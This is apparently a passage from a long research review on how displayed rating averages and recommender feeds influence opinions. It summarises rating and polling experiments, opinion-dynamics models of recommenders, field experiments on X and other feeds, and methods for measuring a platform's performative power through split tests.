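These figures can't be turned into a β, because users saw a score that counted votes, not an average on the scale they used to answer. But they raise a problem for the models, which assume that a display that is too low pulls people down as strongly as one that is too high pulls them up. The three anchored users from the beginning have innate opinions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and a reliance of one half. Under the usual rule, their average stays at 0.5. If people move only when the display is above their own opinion, the two lower users rise to 0.35 and 0.55, the third stays at 0.9, and the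 display settles at 0.6. The average rises even though the platform reports it honestly and everyone has the same reliance.

Aral suggests that this kind of asymmetry helps explain why ratings on Amazon are so often five stars. In a study by Hu, Pavlou and Zhang that Aral discusses, 66 students rated a randomly chosen music CD without seeing earlier ratings, and their ratings formed roughly a bell curve. On Amazon, the same CD had more than twice as many five-star reviews as reviews with any other number of stars. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang attribute the difference to selection, since people who choose to buy a CD are already inclined to like it. Aral points out that Amazon lets people rate things they have not bought, but accepts that selection and fraud could also contribute.

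The rating experiments don't consistently show that either high or low predictions have a stronger effect. In the comedy experiment, the low prediction moved ratings more than the high one did. With the real recommender, the two effects were about equal overall, but among people who watched that same comedy, only the high prediction had a significant effect. Adomavicius and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular shows. The upward bias on the news site may likewise be partly due to its users, who generally preferred positive votes.

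### False rankings

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested a stronger manipulation than a single vote. It reused the Music Lab design, with its unfamiliar songs and visible download counts, but inverted the true popularity ranking and let later participants continue from the false one. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered, however, so the inversion did not last for the market as a whole. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

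Van de Rijt's *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people follow the ranking, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices give others a reason to deviate too, and the better option becomes more popular. This resembles the anchored model, where a false first number has no lasting effect because people keep giving some weight to their own view. The comparison is weaker for the songs that never recovered, since a song at the bottom of a list may get so few listeners that hardly anyone forms a view of it.

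Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, analyzed data from 14,000 users of an online music market. Popularity strongly affected which songs people sampled, but had almost no effect on whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Download counts alone would still have looked like evidence that people adopted the crowd's taste, because people sampled popular songs more often.

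### Polls

For a yes-or-no question, β̄ is the change in actual support divided by the change in reported support. If people who read that 70 percent of the public favors a policy are 4 percentage points more likely to favor it than people who read that 50 percent do, β̄ is 0.2. A few people may have switched sides while the rest ignored the poll, rather than everyone moving slightly.

In *Are Public Opinion Polls Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?*, Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) varied the level of public support that survey respondents read about, and found that respondents' own support for policies tended to follow it. This is the bandwagon effect that most of the models assume. Like the rating experiments, the study measured opinions only once, just after respondents read a poll, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or what happens to somebody who sees a new poll every week.

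People can also have good reasons to move toward a poll result. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* points out that following a group is rational when the group has better information, as when a traveler picks the busy restaurant in an unfamiliar city. An estimate of β includes both this kind of learning and plain conformity. The distinction matters for a platform that shows users their own average opinion, because people who follow the number to learn from it would presumably rely on it less if they knew how much it reflected the influence of earlier numbers they were shown.

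### Do opinions change, or only answers?

In the comedy experiment, predictions had about the same effect on ratings whether people saw them before or after watching. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction probably influences people when they work out their answer, not while they watch. If so, a person might give a comedy four stars instead of three without having enjoyed it any more, and the display changes the data that the platform collects more than it changes people's taste.

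Having already given an answer may matter more than having had the experience. Lu and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on AI labels for news stories. Participants relied less on the label, relative to other people's judgments, if they had already recorded an impression. They gave the label about half as much weight as their impression. If those were the only two influences, β would be about a third, but this conversion is very loose because the underlying model uses probabilities.

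On the news site, positive votes could have risen because the false upvotes attracted voters who were more positive to begin with. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* attributes the result to higher turnout combined with a general preference for positive votes. Aral agrees that turnout rose, but says that the researchers compared changes in turnout with changes in the share of positive votes and found that some people who would have voted negatively voted positively instead. Those people may or may not have changed their opinion of the comment.

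*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that recommendations influence economic behavior as well as ratings. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) takes a more direct approach by collecting people's expectations of films they have not yet seen. Because these expectations are recorded before people choose a film, they can't be merely adjusted ratings, although people could still adjust them to match a prediction on the screen.

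In the models, the platform's average can move even if private opinions stay the same, because the platform observes only what people express. But whether private opinions change affects what happens when the platform stops showing the number. If only people's answers have changed, they should go back to expressing their own view as soon as the number is gone, which is the anchored case. Part of the effect will remain if their beliefs have changed.

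Users may also stop trusting a distorted number. Cosley and colleagues found that people shift their ratings toward a prediction whether or not it is accurate, but can detect a system that manipulates its predictions. A platform that adds a large offset might therefore lower β and lose some of its influence. Detection is probably easier for a personal prediction, which users can compare with their own taste, than for a crowd average. Someone told that 60 percent of users support a policy has no obvious way to tell that the true figure is 44.

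## What do studies of recommender systems say about such feedback?

A displayed average pulls everyone toward the same number, so people on opposite sides of it move closer together. A recommender system usually shows each person content close to their own view, which gives people who disagree no common point to move toward. Researchers who model recommenders have therefore worried more about polarization than about opinions becoming too similar.

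Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, the scale most of these researchers use, and half of a population has an innate opinion of −0.3 while the other half has one of 0.3. Suppose also that everyone is anchored, has a platform reliance of 0.5 and ignores everyone else.

| What people see | Where the two halves settle | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The population's average | −0.15 and 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Their own last opinion | −0.30 and 0.30 | 0.6 |
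| Articles from their own side, all at −1 or 1 | −0.65 and 0.65 | 1.3 |

An accurate personal prediction preserves the difference in opinion, but it can help shrink it if people also talk to friends. The difference grows in the last row because the articles are more extreme than their readers. So a recommender can polarize people if it has only extreme material to offer, or if something makes it favor such material.

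### One reader and one recommender

*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) describes earlier research on these loops. Chaney and colleagues found in 2018 that a system that repeatedly learns from data it has influenced can reduce diversity and become less useful in the long run. Jiang and colleagues found in 2019 that positions can drift to extremes if the system doesn't keep exploring alternatives. Other researchers have since worked out where a user's opinion settles, and have extended the models to include friends, content creators and users who resist.

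Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modeled a single user of a news site. The user's opinion changes by the rule

x(t+1) = a x* + m x(t) + g p(t),

where p is the position of the latest article, always −1 or 1, and the weights a, m and g add up to 1. The user clicks on an article with probability (1 + xp)/2. Someone with an opinion of 0.3 will therefore click on 65 percent of the articles at 1 and 35 percent of those at −1. The recommender keeps track of the click rate for each side. It usually shows the side with the higher rate, but with a small probability ε it shows the other one.

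If one side stays ahead, the user's opinion settles on average at

(1 − β)x* ± β(1 − 2ε), where β = g/(a + g).

This is the anchored rule again, with the average position of the recommended articles in place of the displayed number. In one of the paper's examples, x* is 0.3, a and g are both 0.15, and ε is 0.05. The user's opinion settles at about 0.60 if articles at 1 stay ahead and at about −0.30 if articles at −1 stay ahead. Both outcomes occur in the simulations, and chance in the early clicks helps determine which one occurs.

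A user who has settled at −0.30 clicks on 65 percent of the articles at −1 and 35 percent of those at 1, so the click records support the recommender's choice. But this user now clicks on about 64 percent of all recommendations, and would have clicked on 77 percent after settling at 0.60. The recommender is at a stable point, where its own data do not lead it to change, even though it would get more clicks at the other stable point. A plain average shown to anchored users has only one stable point, but Rossi and colleagues' recommender can have two because it chooses one position over the other instead of averaging.

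The recommender could reduce its effect on opinions by choosing at random more often, but it would get fewer clicks. For a user with an innate opinion of 0 and the same weights, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 would reduce the shift in opinion from 0.45 to 0.25. The click rate would fall from 70 to 56 percent, compared with 50 percent by pure chance. The platform would therefore lose more than two thirds of its extra clicks while reducing the shift by less than half.

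Rossi and colleagues assume that headlines influence the user whether or not the user clicks, and that both sides are equally persuasive, so all the bias comes from the selection of articles. They consider this cautious, because people who responded only to the articles they clicked on would move further. Having only two article positions is less cautious, because if the site also had articles at 0.3 and showed those, this user's opinion would not move.

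Lanzetti and colleagues later studied a whole population of users, with articles that could take any position. According to *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), their study found that recommendations can change every individual's opinion while the distribution of opinions in the population stays the same. A survey that measured only the distribution would then find no effect.

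### Partisan outlets against friends

The users in *Social Learning under Platform Influence* have friends as well as a feed. The platform shows each user a left-wing outlet at −1 or a right-wing outlet at 1, whichever is closer to the user's current opinion. With two friends, opinions change continuously at the rates

dx₁/dt = a(x₂ − x₁) + b(s₁ − x₁)

dx₂/dt = a(x₁ − x₂) + b(s₂ − x₂),

where s is the position of the outlet that the user sees, a is the strength of the friendship and b is the strength of the platform. Friendship pulls the two together, and the outlets pull them apart if they are on different sides. If they stay on different sides, they settle at −b/(2a + b) and b/(2a + b).

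The final gap between the two friends, 2b/(2a + b), does not depend on how far apart they started. With a = b = 1, the recommender widens the gap between friends who start at −0.05 and 0.05 to 0.67, and it narrows the gap between friends who start at −1 and 1 to the same 0.67.

But the starting opinions do affect whether the friends stay on different sides. The paper's formulas give the following results for friends who start at −0.1 and 0.9, with a = 1.

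| Platform strength b | First friend | Second friend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.67 | 0.67 |

At b = 0.5, the second friend pulls the first across the midpoint. The platform then shows both of them the right-wing outlet, and because these users are unanchored, they drift to 1. An even weaker platform would have the same final effect but take longer. Weakening a platform can therefore make final opinions more extreme, as long as it retains some influence.

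The paper proves that two large groups behave approximately like the two friends if the network is dense enough. In an extension with a third, centrist outlet, final polarization is lower when the platform treats more users as moderates. This fits the first table, where people moved apart only because the articles were more extreme than their own opinions.

### Likes, watch time and viral posts

A wider range of content doesn't always prevent polarization. In Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, 500 simulated users watch a feed of short videos whose positions run from −1 to 1. A user with opinion x who sees a video at position s watches a share w of it, and then has the opinion

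x(t+1) = λ[w s + (1 − w)x(t)] + (1 − λ)x*, with w = 1/(1 + exp(−5xs)).

In the main simulations, λ = 0.9. The recommender scores each video on how often the user has liked it, how much of it the user has watched, and its share of everyone's recent likes. Higher-scoring videos are more likely to appear, and a sharpness setting determines how strongly the recommender favors them.

Davidson and Ye ran each set of conditions 50 times. When most users started near the middle, both polarization and extremism increased. With a sharp recommender, the average squared opinion rose by about 69 percent and the average distance from the mean by about 34 percent. When the population started in two camps, both measures fell. As with the two friends, the recommender raised or lowered disagreement toward a level it could sustain.

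Some of the push toward the extremes comes from the assumed viewing habits. A user at 0.5 watches half of a video at 0 but 92 percent of one at 1, so the extreme video has nearly twice the influence, even though both are equally far from the user's opinion. A different formula for watch time might give a noticeably different result.

The popularity score is the part of this model most like a displayed average, because it is the same for every user. In one run, a video at 0.1 went viral after about 800 of the 1,000 rounds. The recommender then showed it to everybody, and opinions gathered between 0.1 and 0.2. In another run with a sharper recommender, no video went viral, and more users ended up at the extremes. Davidson and Ye conclude that popular content can reduce polarization. But it does so by moving people toward whatever becomes popular, which may not be at the center of their original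 opinions.

They also describe related simulations by other researchers. Zhang and colleagues found that the best products rose to the top when a recommender combined personal and popularity-based recommendations, but not when it used popularity alone. Zhou and colleagues found that a recommender that relied only on past ratings was unlikely to remove bias from ratings. Perra and Rocha compared several ways of sorting a timeline. When two opinions were equally common, all but one of the methods left the balance unchanged, but deliberately inserting one opinion into people's timelines quickly shifted the population toward it.

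### Users who decline and creators who adapt

Users may notice that a feed is changing them and start ignoring its recommendations. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model this response. If a user clicks on a recommended article, their next opinion is a weighted average of their innate opinion, their friends' opinions and the article. If they don't click, the article gets no weight and the other two weights increase to compensate. Whenever the user's opinion is more than a set distance from their innate opinion, the model divides their probability of clicking by a fixed number.

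Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a user's probability of clicking falls to zero if the recommendation and the friends' opinions are far enough from the user's innate opinion. However, the recommendations can still influence that user through friends. Suppose everyone's innate opinion is 0, the platform shows everyone articles at 1, and the weights are 0.5 for the innate opinion, 0.25 for friends and 0.25 for the article. People who always click settle at 0.33. One person who stops clicking entirely, while their friends continue, settles at 0.11, which is two thirds less.

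The proofs assume the platform keeps recommending the same thing, and only the simulations include a recommender that tries alternatives. A real platform might respond to a reluctant user by finding something more tempting.

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models content that changes as well. Creators move toward the opinions of the users who watch them, while users move toward their friends and the creators they watch. Both keep some attachment to their original positions. The researchers measure satisfaction by how close the content is to a user's opinion, so a recommender that always offers the closest creators satisfies users most in the short run. But it also causes the creators to form clusters, and over time less content remains between them.

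Schüepp and colleagues propose a recommender that takes account of the people who can influence a user within d steps in the social network. A small d gives higher satisfaction and more clusters than a large d. With a very large d, recommendations for different users would presumably depend on many of the same people, so the system would start to resemble a shared display.

### What happens when a platform rewards engagement too much?

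The platforms in these models follow fixed rules. Mariano and Frasca instead give the platform a goal and ask what it would do to achieve it. Their model covers many users and topics, but the main idea needs only one user, whose opinion would be neutral without recommendations. If the user's opinion is x and the recommendation is u, the platform tries to keep the following cost low:

−e xu + p x² + r u².

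The first term rewards engagement, which is high when the opinion and the recommendation are both extreme and on the same side. The second penalizes extreme opinions and the third extreme recommendations. For any given x, the cheapest recommendation is u = ex/2r, which leaves a cost of

(p − e²/4r) x².

If e² is less than 4pr, the platform scores highest when the user is moderate. If e² is greater, its score improves as the user becomes more extreme. When p = r = 1, the threshold is e = 2, and at e = 3 the recommendation with the best immediate score is always one and a half times as extreme as the user's current opinion.

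Mariano and Frasca prove that a general version of this condition guarantees a best policy under which opinions settle down. Without that guarantee, the best policy may let opinions grow without limit, or there may be no best policy at all. (Opinions in this model have no maximum, so in practice "without limit" would mean the end of the scale.)

A second paper by Mariano and Frasca, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), adds a penalty c(u − x)² for recommendations far from the user's current opinion. The penalty helps only within limits. A very large c forces the platform to show people their own opinion, and the remaining cost is (p + r − e)x², which is negative if e exceeds p + r. The penalty can raise the safe limit on e from 4 to at most 5 when p = 4 and r = 1, but it does not raise the limit at all when p = r = 1.

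The platform in both papers knows every user's opinion and exactly how people respond to what it shows them. Real recommenders have to learn this from clicks, so the papers describe the outcomes a company's goals would lead to if its system were very good at pursuing them.

### Experiments on real feeds

The best evidence that a feed can change political opinions comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest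 had used the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's answers in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. A combined measure of political attitudes moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent range 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification did not change noticeably, and neither did affective polarization, the difference between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one.

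Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on attitudes. If it had undone the original effect, the combined measure should have fallen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.02, so the data rule out a full reversal among these users.

Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1 percent of posts, compared with 14.6 percent), more posts from political activists, and less than half as many from news organizations. By the end, 11.7 percent of people who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who did not switch. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, and the researchers estimate that switching the algorithm on increased the number of posts from conservative accounts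 there by 60 percent.

In the averaging models, an anchored person returns to their earlier opinion once the platform corrects its display. On X, a user's list of followed accounts preserves some of the algorithm's past choices, so turning the algorithm off does not fully restore the old display. This is similar to high persistence, except that the old output is stored in the user's follow list.

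The asymmetry might also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed, who were older, better educated and more interested in news, react differently. It remained after the researchers adjusted for such traits, but they can't rule out differences they did not measure. The effect also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and most participants' compliance was self-reported.

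*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) supports the idea that the accounts people follow influence their views. During the 2024 US elections, the researchers gave young adults incentives to follow particular video creators. Following progressive creators moved their policy attitudes to the left.

Other experiments have found little or no effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that earlier studies on Facebook and Instagram reduced reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources, removed political ads or restored chronological order, and that none of these changes affected political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that turning an algorithm off may come too late to reveal the effects it has already had.

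That explanation doesn't apply to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). Liu, Hu and colleagues gave people more partisan video recommendations on an imitation of YouTube and found no detectable polarizing effect in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. But people watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. If each exposure has a small, lasting effect, an experiment this short could easily miss it.

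Two experiments used browser extensions to change the order of posts on participants' screens. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Showing people less partisan hostility made their feelings toward the other party about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues then tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 points on the same kind of scale, and reduced a broader index of polarization by only 0.03 standard deviations.

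Stray and colleagues found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes the main effect as small and reports that survey questions placed in people's feeds showed no effect. The two extension experiments agree, so a small real effect is fairly plausible. However, the effect is that people dislike the other party less, whereas x in the models usually represents a person's opinion on a policy.

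### Which studies close the loop?

The studies differ in how much of the feedback loop they include. A feed can respond to one person's changed behavior, or a company can retrain its whole system on everyone's changed behavior. Participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues could affect their own feeds, but a few thousand people would hardly alter what X's algorithm learns from all its users.

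| Study | What responds to changed opinions | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | Choice of articles, through clicks | The two article positions |
| *Social Learning under Platform Influence* | Choice of outlet, by a set rule | The outlets' positions |
| Davidson and Ye | Recommendations, through likes, watch time and popularity | The available videos |
| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | Users' clicking and, in simulations, recommendations | Recommendations, in the proofs |
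| Schüepp and colleagues | Recommendations and creators' content | The social network |
| Mariano and Frasca | Recommendations, from known opinions | The platform's goals |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Each participant's own feed and followed accounts | Nearly everyone else's behavior |
| Piccardi and colleagues; Stray and colleagues | The platform's feed before reranking | The reranking rule and nearly everyone else's behavior |

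The models that include the full feedback loop use simulated users, and the experiments with real users include only part of it. Experimenters can't easily test the full loop within one platform. If the company retrained its system on the treated users' behavior, the new system would also affect the control group, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect they shared. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better if a whole platform adopted them, because friends would influence one another and creators would adapt. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

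### What carries over to a displayed average

Showing people an accurate average of their opinions does not push them toward extremes the way a recommender can. The average always lies between the lowest and highest opinions, so people who move toward it stay within the original range. A recommender can push people beyond that range because the articles it shows may be more extreme than any reader's opinion.

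The possibility of two stable outcomes carries over only if the platform turns opinions into winners and losers. Rossi and colleagues describe two earlier models of product recommendation. In the first, a product's chance of being recommended is proportional to its popularity. In the second, the chance rises nonlinearly with popularity, and only this model produces hits. A star average is like the first model, but a site that also sorts restaurants by their stars may behave more like the second.

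Under Mariano and Frasca's formula, a platform seeking engagement would benefit from a divided population if it used personal feeds, but from a one-sided population if it showed everybody the same u. The reward for a shared display depends on the average opinion multiplied by u, so two equal camps at −0.3 and 0.3 produce no reward, whatever the platform shows. If 60 percent of people are at 0.3 and the rest are at −0.3, the average is 0.06, and the platform gains by showing something on the majority's side.

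On a personal feed, users who decline recommendations mainly protect themselves and, to some extent, their friends. When the platform displays an average instead, users who ignore it pull it toward their own opinions, and everyone else sees the result.

The small effects in the feed experiments do not show that the platform reliance β is small. The researchers changed which posts people saw, not a number on the scale of the survey questions, so there is no change in a displayed value to divide the effects by. A test on a few users would also understate the effect of a shared display. If a platform adds a fixed amount to the average that a small group of anchored users sees, it measures only the first-round shift, without the build-up that would follow if everyone saw the raised number.

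Finally, a shared average brings people together only if they move toward it. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) examines people who may react against opposing views. In that model, wider exposure reduces divisions when people are drawn to what they see and deepens them when enough people are repelled. The paper suggests that this may be one reason field experiments on exposure to the other side have had mixed results, but it doesn't claim that those experiments establish this explanation. In the example at the start, if everyone moved away from the average by half their distance from it, the two halves would settle at −0.45 and 0.45. The rating experiments suggest that people rarely react this way to a predicted score for a joke or a comedy, but more people might do so when shown an average of opinions on immigration.

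## How can a platform's influence on opinion be measured and limited?

A displayed average can match people's opinions exactly even if seeing it changed those opinions, so investigators can't detect the platform's influence by checking whether the average is accurate. They have to compare what people think with what they would have thought if they had seen a different display.

### Performative power

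Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this comparison into a definition. Let F be the set of changes a firm could make. If z(u) is the outcome for user u under the current system, and z_f(u) is the outcome if the firm makes change f, then

performative power = the maximum, over all f in F, of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] across users.

The outcome can be clicks, watch time or an opinion, and dist is whatever measure of distance suits it.

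The formula averages distances, so movements in opposite directions don't cancel. In the earlier example of three anchored users at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with a reliance of one half, showing them their average opinion left that average unchanged but moved the users' opinions by 0.13 on average. Because the site can choose whether to show the number, its performative power is at least 0.13.

Testing a single change gives only a lower bound on a platform's power, because power is defined as the maximum effect over all possible changes. A small measured effect therefore doesn't prove that the platform has little power. The result also depends on when the investigator measures the outcome. If users have a reliance of 0.9 and the platform can add up to 0.02 to the average it shows, its power is 0.018 after one round and 0.18 in the long run.

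Hardt and colleagues proposed the measure partly for antitrust cases, where regulators struggle to define the market a digital platform belongs to. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services reduces it to zero. But people in that model change their behavior to earn a better prediction, so the result doesn't imply that a second ratings site would stop people from believing the first.

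### An experiment on search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power on real search engines without the companies' help. They wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that could change a search results page before the user saw it. For each new search, it randomly either left the page alone or made one of several changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding ads. It never added anything to the page, and the setup took about 40 milliseconds.

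Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google. The top result normally received 43 percent of clicks. When an extension moved it down one place, it received 24 percent, and moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. A one-place drop combined with ads and shopping boxes reduced its clicks by 66 percent, although shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2 percent of the recorded events.

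In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. The clicks each ranking produced therefore seemed to confirm it, which made it close to performatively stable. However, Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did in that position, so relevance mattered too.

The participants were a convenience sample of people the researchers had contacted personally. It is somewhat reassuring that the European Commission, in its antitrust case against Google, had reported a similar effect from a two-place drop. *Performative Power* takes an earlier estimate from a study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view. That effect is much smaller in absolute terms, but it is 21 percent of the second slot's click rate.

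The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is the closest later measurement of opinion rather than clicks. Switching the algorithm on for users who had chosen the chronological feed shifted their political attitudes, and the size of that shift is a lower bound on X's power over those attitudes.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) suggests that even small changes to a feed can matter. A campaign on a video platform altered at most one in 400 recommendations but raised total usage by about 2 percent and night usage by nearly 15 percent that week. Engagement stayed higher for several weeks. The paper concludes that a one-time change in content probably doesn't fully explain the effect. One possible explanation is that the recommender learned from the extra viewing.

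Researchers who measure how a change affects individual searches can extend the result to all users only if they assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's behavior. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider this reasonable for search ads over a short period, because people rarely see each other's clicks. The assumption fails on a site that displays its users' average opinion, because each person sees a summary of everyone else's answers.

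### What an ordinary split test misses

Companies usually test a change by showing it to a random share of users and comparing them with the rest, which they call a split test or A/B test. Suppose a platform adds b to the average that a share p of its users see, and shows the others the true average of everyone's opinions. All users are anchored and have the same reliance β. Random assignment gives both groups the same innate average, x̄*. If x̄ is the long-run average of the whole population, the two groups settle at

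treated average = (1 − β)x̄* + β(x̄ + b)

untreated average = (1 − β)x̄* + βx̄.

The difference between them is βb. But weighting the two averages by p and 1 − p gives x̄ = (1 − β)x̄* + βx̄ + pβb, and so

x̄ − x̄* = pβb/(1 − β).

The table shows the long-run results when β = 0.9 and b = 0.02.

| Share of users treated | Rise among treated | Rise among untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
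| 10 percent | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 50 percent | 0.099 | 0.081 | 0.018 |
| Everyone | 0.180 | – | – |

If the company showed the raised number to some users and compared them with the rest, it would measure an effect of 0.018, whatever the size of the treated group. That is a tenth of the effect of showing the raised number to everyone. The comparison leaves out most of the effect because the treated users raise the average that the untreated users see, so the untreated users' opinions rise too.

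Running the test for longer doesn't help, because the difference between the two groups stays at 0.018 from the first round onward. With unanchored users, the difference approaches b, which is 0.02 here, while both groups drift together toward the end of the scale.

An analyst who trusted the anchored model could divide 0.018 by 0.02 to get β = 0.9, then apply the multiplier 1/(1 − β). When reliance is this high, a small error in β greatly changes the prediction. If the estimate of β could be off by 0.03 either way, the predicted effect of a full launch would range from 0.13 to 0.27.

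A split test misses a share β of the long-run effect, so its error is much smaller when people rely little on the display. With the values of 0.08 to 0.35 from the rating experiments, it would miss at most about a third of the effect. The tenfold error would occur only if people relied on the display far more than those experiments found, or if its influence accumulated over many exposures.

Companies that compare two versions of a recommender have a similar problem when both versions learn from the same data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) distinguishes the global treatment effect, which compares treating everyone with treating nobody, from the difference between two groups in a shared system. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the error caused by sharing data symbiosis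 bias. In their worst simulated cases, an ordinary test overstated how often users would accept an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten.

A real test that promoted recently published content in some countries also showed signs that data from those countries had influenced recommendations elsewhere. Among the countries without the promotion, those whose users had tastes closer to those of users in the promoted countries also watched more of this content. The researchers caution that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

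### Separating the feedback loops

A company can measure the full effect by giving each group its own loop. If treated users see their own group's average plus 0.02, and untreated users see only their own group's average, the first group settles 0.18 above the second. The separation has to be almost complete, however. With two groups of equal size, if a share s of each display's weight comes from the other group's opinions, the difference is

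βb / (1 − β(1 − 2s)).

With β = 0.9, a leak of only 5 percent reduces the measured effect from 0.18 to 0.095. With a 50 percent leak, the formula gives 0.018, the same as the ordinary test.

Keeping each group's data separate can create another bias in recommender tests, because each algorithm has less to learn from and one may be affected more than the other. Estimating an average takes much less data, so this bias should matter less when a platform displays average opinion. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes sharing the data but weighting each observation by how likely it is to have come from one group or the other. This helps when the two versions collect different kinds of data, but it would not by itself remove the display's influence from an opinion.

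If users talk to one another, separate averages aren't enough, because a treated user may have untreated friends. The company would have to randomize whole communities and compute an average for each. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) points out that people in the interior of a cluster, whose contacts all receive the same treatment, experience something close to a full launch. Randomizing communities lowers precision, since 100 towns provide only 100 independent assignments, however many people live in them. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes a system for production use that recovers some of the lost precision with data on users' earlier behavior.

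Such a test also needs time. If the platform updates its average weekly and β is 0.9, two fully separate groups will differ by 0.034 after two weeks and 0.134 after thirteen. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report from a workshop with 26 experts that industry experiments typically last three days to three months.

The workshop's participants thought short and long tests rarely show effects in opposite directions. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the two-week results would have led to the same launch decision as the two-month results 95 percent of the time. But this agreement doesn't show that either test measures the effect of a shared feedback loop. In the example with one shared average, a two-week and a two-month split test would give the same result, and both would be wrong by a factor of ten.

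Long tests are still useful for finding effects that develop slowly in individuals. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls and left it that way. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

A long-term holdout is a group from which the company withholds something. To measure the effect of a displayed average, the holdout must never see that average, because otherwise its opinions would move with everyone else's. In the earlier example of opponents and supporters of a policy, the average rose from 0.44 to 0.60, but a holdout that never saw the display would still average 0.44.

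A platform can make the same comparison more easily by asking new users for their opinion before they see the number. If opinions vary as much as in that example, the average of 100 newcomers would typically be off by about 0.03, accurate enough to reveal a gap of 0.16. But newcomers may differ from established users, and some will already have heard the number from friends or the news.

### Who can run these tests?

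The company controls the average that users see, so it is in the best position to run such experiments. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that this leaves experiments mostly to the platforms, while independent researchers can observe less and their work may conflict with platform rules.

Outside researchers can still measure people's first reaction to a displayed average. According to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to browser-extension experiments, an extension can edit the social metrics on a page as well as reorder posts. Researchers could use one to change the average shown to a few hundred volunteers and estimate β. They could not observe how the effect builds up, because the platform would still show everyone else the unaltered average.

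*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing whether predictions affect outcomes at all by randomly assigning people one of two predictions and checking whether the outcomes differ. Existing records can sometimes replace a new experiment, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that the platform must have recorded its predictions, and that the predictions must have varied in a suitable way, for example at random.

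*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) suggests that platforms also record the content their algorithm could have shown but did not, along with the relative probabilities. This would work for a feed that selects content partly by chance. A site that always shows everyone the same calculated average has no alternatives to record, so it would have to introduce some deliberately.

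### Keeping exposed opinions out of the average

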